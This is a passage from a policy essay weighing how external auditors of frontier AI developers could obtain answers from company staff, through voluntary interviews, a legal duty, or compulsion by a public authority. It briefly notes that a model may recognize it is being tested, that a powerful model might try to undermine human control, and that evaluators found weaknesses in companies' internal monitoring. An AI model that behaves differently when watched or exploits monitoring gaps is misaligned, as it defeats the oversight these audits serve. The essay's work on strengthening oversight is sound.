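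Ajeya Cotra's argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) could also support this position, although she does not use it to oppose interviews. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, thinks the science does not yet justify talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't yet make standardized safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. She therefore wants the evidence to be open, so that safety standards don't depend on judgments outsiders can't examine. Private interviews could make that problem worse, because readers would have to trust the auditor's impression of someone they can't question.

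But Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. People outside the company can see that material only if they are given private access.

Testing the finished model has limits too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three: a model can do harm inside the company long before release, much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, and a model may recognize that it is being tested. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught the behavior behind the Hugging Face hack, because that behavior arose much earlier in development. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that the results of even a well-run test may not reveal much about other settings.

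Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. Its argument for earlier and wider access is still strong, but it supports interviews less well, since an auditor can study an early version of a model or a monitoring log without talking to anyone. Interviews would help most in assessing the company's procedures. For example, a written policy might require staff to investigate every alert, while the people on duty know that they ignore most of them.

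### Private interviews that staff can decline

METR published the clearest proposal of this kind on October 14, 2026. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, that assessments be published promptly, and that everyone be open about redactions and limits on access.

These three requests depend on each other. An employee is more likely to criticize a test if no manager is listening, but the criticism helps little if it appears a year after the company has acted on the result. If the company refuses some interviews, readers need to know that before they rely on the auditor's conclusion. In Reuters' account, METR asked developers to allow the interviews but did not ask for a penalty for employees who decline. For incidents, METR has proposed combining employee interviews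 with transcripts and a study of the training conditions that might have encouraged the behavior, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

The best argument for this approach is that most of what auditors need to learn isn't secret wrongdoing. An engineer who isn't worried about a penalty can say "I'm not sure we got that right" and help the auditor look into it. Companies can also start without waiting for a legislature. Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access the day after the proposal, although it did not guarantee private interviews.

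Evaluators had asked for related protections a month earlier. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on September 18, called on all frontier developers to embed independent evaluators. Its conditions include:

- **Independence.** Evaluators should have full editorial control, and should disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. Frontier developers should not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what they find.
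- **Differing views.** Companies should embed several organizations with different expertise. They should let evaluators report where they disagree with each other or with the company's employees.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators should be open about their methods, their findings, their access and the terms of their work, and companies should actively help them to be.

The condition on differing views matters most for interviews, because an evaluator can't report a disagreement with employees without finding out what they think. The condition on independence may be the hardest to meet. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work, and Tom's Guide points out that the two companies already run a joint business group. That arrangement seems unlikely to satisfy the letter.

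Brundage and colleagues also favor interviewing staff, with more interviews when an audit is meant to provide more confidence. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly judge a particular system. At the higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines the whole organization.

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
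|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice | Recommended as a baseline for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at company-level risks | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted than at AAL-2 | Not yet technically and organizationally feasible |
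| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet technically and organizationally feasible |

The levels measure how confident an auditor can be, but don't establish whether anyone should have to answer. In principle, a company could reach a high level by cooperating fully. This would be much harder if several important witnesses declined to answer, since the auditor would need another way to rule out that they were hiding something.

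OpenAI's version of voluntary review is more restrictive. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the company said in September 2026 that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing starts. It also said that assessors should control their findings while developers protect sensitive information. The problem with agreeing on the scope in advance is that auditors often don't know whom they need to question until they have seen the evidence. The team that studied the Hugging Face hack needed two more visits to resolve questions that came up during its first.

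### A legal right to answers

Nobody in AI seems to have published a case for making individual employees answer a private auditor. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors come closest, but the Act places the duty to provide access to personnel on the company. The model for a personal duty is the UK law that entitles financial auditors to answers from a company's staff.

There is still a good case for compelling answers. An auditor with a legal right to answers can decide which explanations it needs without bargaining over each one. A legal duty to answer would also apply to every developer. Under the voluntary system, a company that opens itself to questioning may look worse than a competitor that doesn't, simply because more of its problems become public.

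A legal duty to answer could also protect employees who want to talk. Colleagues may resent an engineer for volunteering a criticism, but if the law required an answer, the engineer could explain that they had to give one. This matters more since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. According to CNBC, one of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues worried the company would search their phones for messages to third parties. A duty to answer would not by itself protect anyone from retaliation, but it would make it harder for a company to treat an honest answer as disloyal.

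A right to compel answers would help less with questions of judgment, such as whether the elicitation was good enough, and it wouldn't help if someone had forgotten why they restarted a run six months ago.

### Compulsion by a public authority

No one seems to have published a full proposal for this in AI either. The FRONTIER Act includes part of it, since its licensed auditors could refer violations to prosecutors. US accounting comes closer, because the PCAOB can ask the SEC to subpoena people the PCAOB can't compel itself.

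If the engineer won't explain the broken log, the auditor might first ask colleagues and check records. If these don't resolve the question, it would refer the matter to an agency with a short statement of what it wants to know, why the answer could change its conclusion and what it has already tried. The company and the engineer could object. The agency would then decide whether to require testimony, and the auditor would receive any relevant answer in confidence.

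This keeps the power to compel answers with a body accountable to courts and elected officials, and uses the auditor's main strength, knowing what to ask. The agency would see very few cases, because most people would probably answer once they knew that refusing could lead to a subpoena.

Public officials already follow up informally on evaluators' reports. On September 9, 2026, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) sent OpenAI questions about the Hugging Face hack, including whether METR and Redwood had received unrestricted access to the relevant logs for the whole operation and, if not, why not. That is a good question to ask after an evaluator discloses the limits of its work. But OpenAI did not have to answer the senator's letter, and the question was about logs, not what staff had told the evaluators.

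Existing agencies are too slow and too narrow in scope for the job. Congress would have to give one of them a mandate that covers safety evaluations, a short deadline for decisions and permission to pass answers back to the auditor. The auditor's contract would also have to allow referrals, or the company could claim that telling the agency about the broken log breached confidentiality.

### Would people still speak freely?

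Critics could object that compelling answers makes people speak and write defensively. If a careless statement to an auditor might bring a fine, an engineer has good reason to consult a lawyer first and answer as narrowly as possible. Teams may also stop writing down their doubts, which would make the documents that every kind of audit relies on less informative.

Part of this effect would be harmless. "I think we used the best scaffolding, but I didn't check" is a more defensive answer than "yes", but it is also a better one. Staff already work under the threat of lawsuits and regulatory investigations, so they wouldn't be perfectly candid without compulsion either. A law could reduce the harm by punishing only deliberate or reckless falsehoods, limiting how prosecutors can use the answers and requiring companies to keep drafts. Even so, this seems to me the most serious objection to using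 compulsion routinely, though it is much weaker against a power that an agency uses a few times a year.

Compelling answers could also shift blame from executives to junior staff. The engineer who ran a test is the easiest person to question about it, while an executive can truthfully say that they relied on the team. But testimony from less senior people can also move blame upward, as it did when Thiokol's engineers testified about the Challenger launch. The risk to junior staff is greatest if a law covers only the people who produce evaluations. The law should also cover whoever approved the result, so that auditors can ask executives why they considered it good enough.

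A related worry is that people will avoid evaluation work. Engineers can choose other jobs at the same company, and few would want one with a personal legal risk. There seems to be no evidence on how large this effect would be. People still become accountants in Britain, but they join a profession with established rules, while an engineer asked to judge whether a model is dangerous has no comparable standard to follow. Legislators could remove much of the incentive to switch teams by applying the duty to everyone with relevant knowledge, including the people who train the models. Fear of the employer may also deter people, as Balesni's account suggests, but compulsion doesn't cause that fear.

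### Secrets and private power

Developers' fear of leaks is hard to resolve because the information a company most wants to protect can also be what an auditor needs to judge a model's risk, as a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters.

Evaluators can protect files fairly well, but file controls don't cover what an interviewer remembers. METR (2026) restricts most of its services to approved devices and lets researchers see transcripts only from models they have permission to access. Even so, METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

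The number of extra people who learn a company's secrets can be small. Anthropic already shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, so a METR team of six adds about 3% to that group. Secrets would spread much further if any auditor could compel answers than if only a few licensed teams could. Whether the answers are voluntary matters less, because an engineer who talks freely in a voluntary interview may reveal more than one who is compelled to answer a single narrow question.

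The objection to giving private bodies coercive power is harder to answer. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organizations are closely tied to the AI industry and to each other through donors and staff. For example, a METR board member and former chief operating officer was also a founding advisor at Transluce. The sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds that the employment check in the forum's independence standard, AEF-1, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation.

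Gaps in a standard don't show that any evaluator has softened a finding, and Bak-Coleman goes too far in calling the evaluations "clearly captured". But METR has acknowledged that its need for good relations with developers affected what it published. An evaluator that relies on a company to invite it back might also never use a power to compel answers from that company's staff. Giving the evaluator that power could therefore put staff at risk without doing much to constrain the developer.

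Supporters of a legal right could reply that the auditor would only ask the questions, while a court would decide on any punishment. Brundage and colleagues propose other safeguards that would help, though not as conditions for compulsion: accreditation, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. None of these safeguards exists yet for frontier AI, and until they do, the argument for leaving compulsion to a public authority is considerably stronger.

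### If the company has something to hide

Voluntary interviews are most likely to fail when they matter most, because a company hiding a serious problem has the strongest reason to refuse. METR's request for openness about limits partly addresses this, since a published refusal is itself evidence.

How strongly a refusal suggests a hidden flaw depends on how often companies refuse for innocent reasons. Suppose auditors make 1,000 interview requests, and in 100 of them the company is hiding a serious flaw. If companies refuse 80% of those requests and 20% of the others, 80 refusals will come from companies hiding a flaw and 180 will be innocent. A refusal then raises the chance of a hidden flaw from 10% to 31%. If companies refuse only 5% of the other requests, a refusal raises it to 64%. A strong norm of agreeing to interviews could therefore provide some of the benefits of a legal duty.

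Companies would adapt, however. Suppose that in half of the 80 cases where they would have refused an interview in order to hide a flaw, they now offer a well-briefed manager instead. Even with few innocent refusals, only 47% of refusals would then be hiding a flaw, and companies would have allowed interviews in 60 of the 100 cases with a flaw. The norm works only if the auditor also chooses whom to interview.

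None of this works if the refusal stays secret, as it could during METR's Frontier Risk Report. Publicity also has to harm the company, and a developer with loyal customers may decide to tolerate a few critical paragraphs. Compulsion is stronger in that case, but it doesn't guarantee the truth. People already willing to deceive an auditor may lie under a legal duty too, and the auditor would still need records to catch them.

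### What divides the four positions

The deepest disagreement is over whether the main danger is concealment or honest error. If it is honest error, auditors should mostly retest models and have relaxed conversations with staff, and threatening penalties could do more harm than good. The known cases suggest honest error more than concealment. For example, Anthropic first gave METR a wrong answer about training pressure on the chain of thought, apparently by mistake, and corrected it without any legal threat.

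But voluntary reviews are a poor way to estimate how much companies conceal, because a successful deception would not appear in them. It also matters whom a company hides things from. Anthropic left unfavorable examples out of its public August report but showed them to METR. That supports more openness toward the public, but gives no reason to compel answers to auditors. Sworn testimony from the FTC's inquiry or the lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack could provide better evidence. If witnesses described problems that the company had kept from METR and Redwood, the case for compulsion would be much stronger.

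People also disagree about whether evaluators can stay independent without legal power. METR's recent experience is fairly encouraging, since it shows that evaluators evidently don't always lose access after critical findings. METR found new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026 and received employee-like access in October. On October 22 it published weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI signed another agreement with it the following month, though with a narrower scope than METR wanted. But METR is unusually well known and well funded, so a smaller organization might be easier to replace. A public record of which evaluators companies stop inviting, and what those evaluators had found, would help settle the question.

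A third disagreement is about how much of a safety evaluation is factual. If Cotra is right that the science is too immature to produce claims that outsiders can verify, compelled answers will often be opinions, and open evidence should come first. But even an immature evaluation contains many facts, such as which tests the team dropped and who objected. Auditors could show how much this matters by publishing how many questions they could not resolve, and whether each one needed a record, another test or an answer from a particular person.

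Finally, a referral is more useful the faster the public authority acts on it. A trial with a fixed deadline would show whether an authority can act within weeks. If it can't, people who want answers before a release will have to choose between relying on the company to cooperate and giving auditors their own power to compel answers.
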